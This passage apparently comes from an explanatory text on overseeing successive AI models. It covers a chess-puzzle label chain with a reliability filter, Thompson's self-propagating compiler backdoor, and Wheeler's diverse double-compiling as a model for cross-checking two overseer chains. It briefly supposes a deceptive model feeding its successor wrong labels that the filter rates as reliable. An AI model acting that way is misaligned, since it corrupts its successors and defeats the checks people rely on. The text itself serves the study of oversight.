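Another way to limit inherited errors is to test each new overseer on problems whose answers people already know. Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran this kind of chain with chess puzzles. The smallest model labelled each puzzle with its predicted best move, a larger model was trained on those labels and then labelled puzzles for the next model, and so on.

Before each step, a filter kept only the labels that seemed most reliable. The filter was a small network, trained on puzzles with known solutions, that used the teacher's internal activity to predict whether the teacher's move was right. The table shows how many test puzzles the largest model solved after different kinds of training.

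| Source of the labels | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model directly | 38.1% | 44.1% |
| Chain of increasingly large models | 39.1% | 48.2% |

Training on the same number of correct labels from the official solutions gave 40.0%. The filtered chain did better, mainly because the filter also selected puzzles that were more useful to learn from. A chain can therefore improve as it gets longer, but without the filter it gained only one percentage point.

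The experiment tested chess skill, and the weak teachers' mistakes were unintentional. A deceptive model might give its successor wrong labels that the filter classifies as reliable. The filter also worked less well when the researchers moved it to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

The larger problem is that people lack known answers for the tasks where they most need help. The finance staff can test a model on old claims, but perhaps not on contracts that are too complex for them. They can also test it on tasks that are hard to do but easy to check, such as finding the one clause that contradicts another. But they can't easily check a model's judgment of whether a contract is wise.

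### A second route to the same result

Software engineers faced the problem of inherited flaws long before language models existed. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to a login program. Compilers are programs too, and engineers normally use an existing compiler to build the next one. Thompson showed that a corrupted compiler can also detect when it is building a compiler and insert the same corruption into it. Reading every line of the new compiler's source code, or that of any later version, won't reveal the corruption because the source code is clean.

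David A. Wheeler developed a test for this, which he calls diverse double-compiling. Suppose engineers have the source code of compiler A, a compiled copy of A that they don't trust, and an unrelated compiler, B.

1. They use B to build a new copy of A from its source code.
2. They use this new copy to build A from the same source code again.
3. They compare the result, bit by bit, with the copy of A that they don't trust.

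The copy from the first step will look different from the original, because B translates programs in its own way. But if both behave as A's source code specifies, they should produce the same output when they build the same program. A difference in the third step may therefore be due to corruption. If the two files match, the original corresponds to its source code, provided that B doesn't contain the same corruption.

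Engineers don't need to trust B in general. It may be slow or have faults of its own, as long as it doesn't share this one. Wheeler's test only works with compilers that give the same output every time, and it doesn't show that the source code itself is harmless.

For AI models, the closest equivalent is a second chain of overseers that starts with a different first model and uses different training data. The company could give both chains the same cases and investigate whenever they disagree. The chains have to stay separate. Bisconti and colleagues warn that supervisors can fail together if they align with one another's judgements.

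This comparison is much weaker than Wheeler's. A language model has no source code that specifies exactly what it should do, and two sound models can disagree about a difficult contract. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

Rare flaws are the hardest to find this way. If one chain has a flaw that affects one case in 1,000, a comparison of 100 random cases will miss it about 90% of the time. The company would need to compare about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing a disagreement, and someone would still have to work out which chain was wrong.
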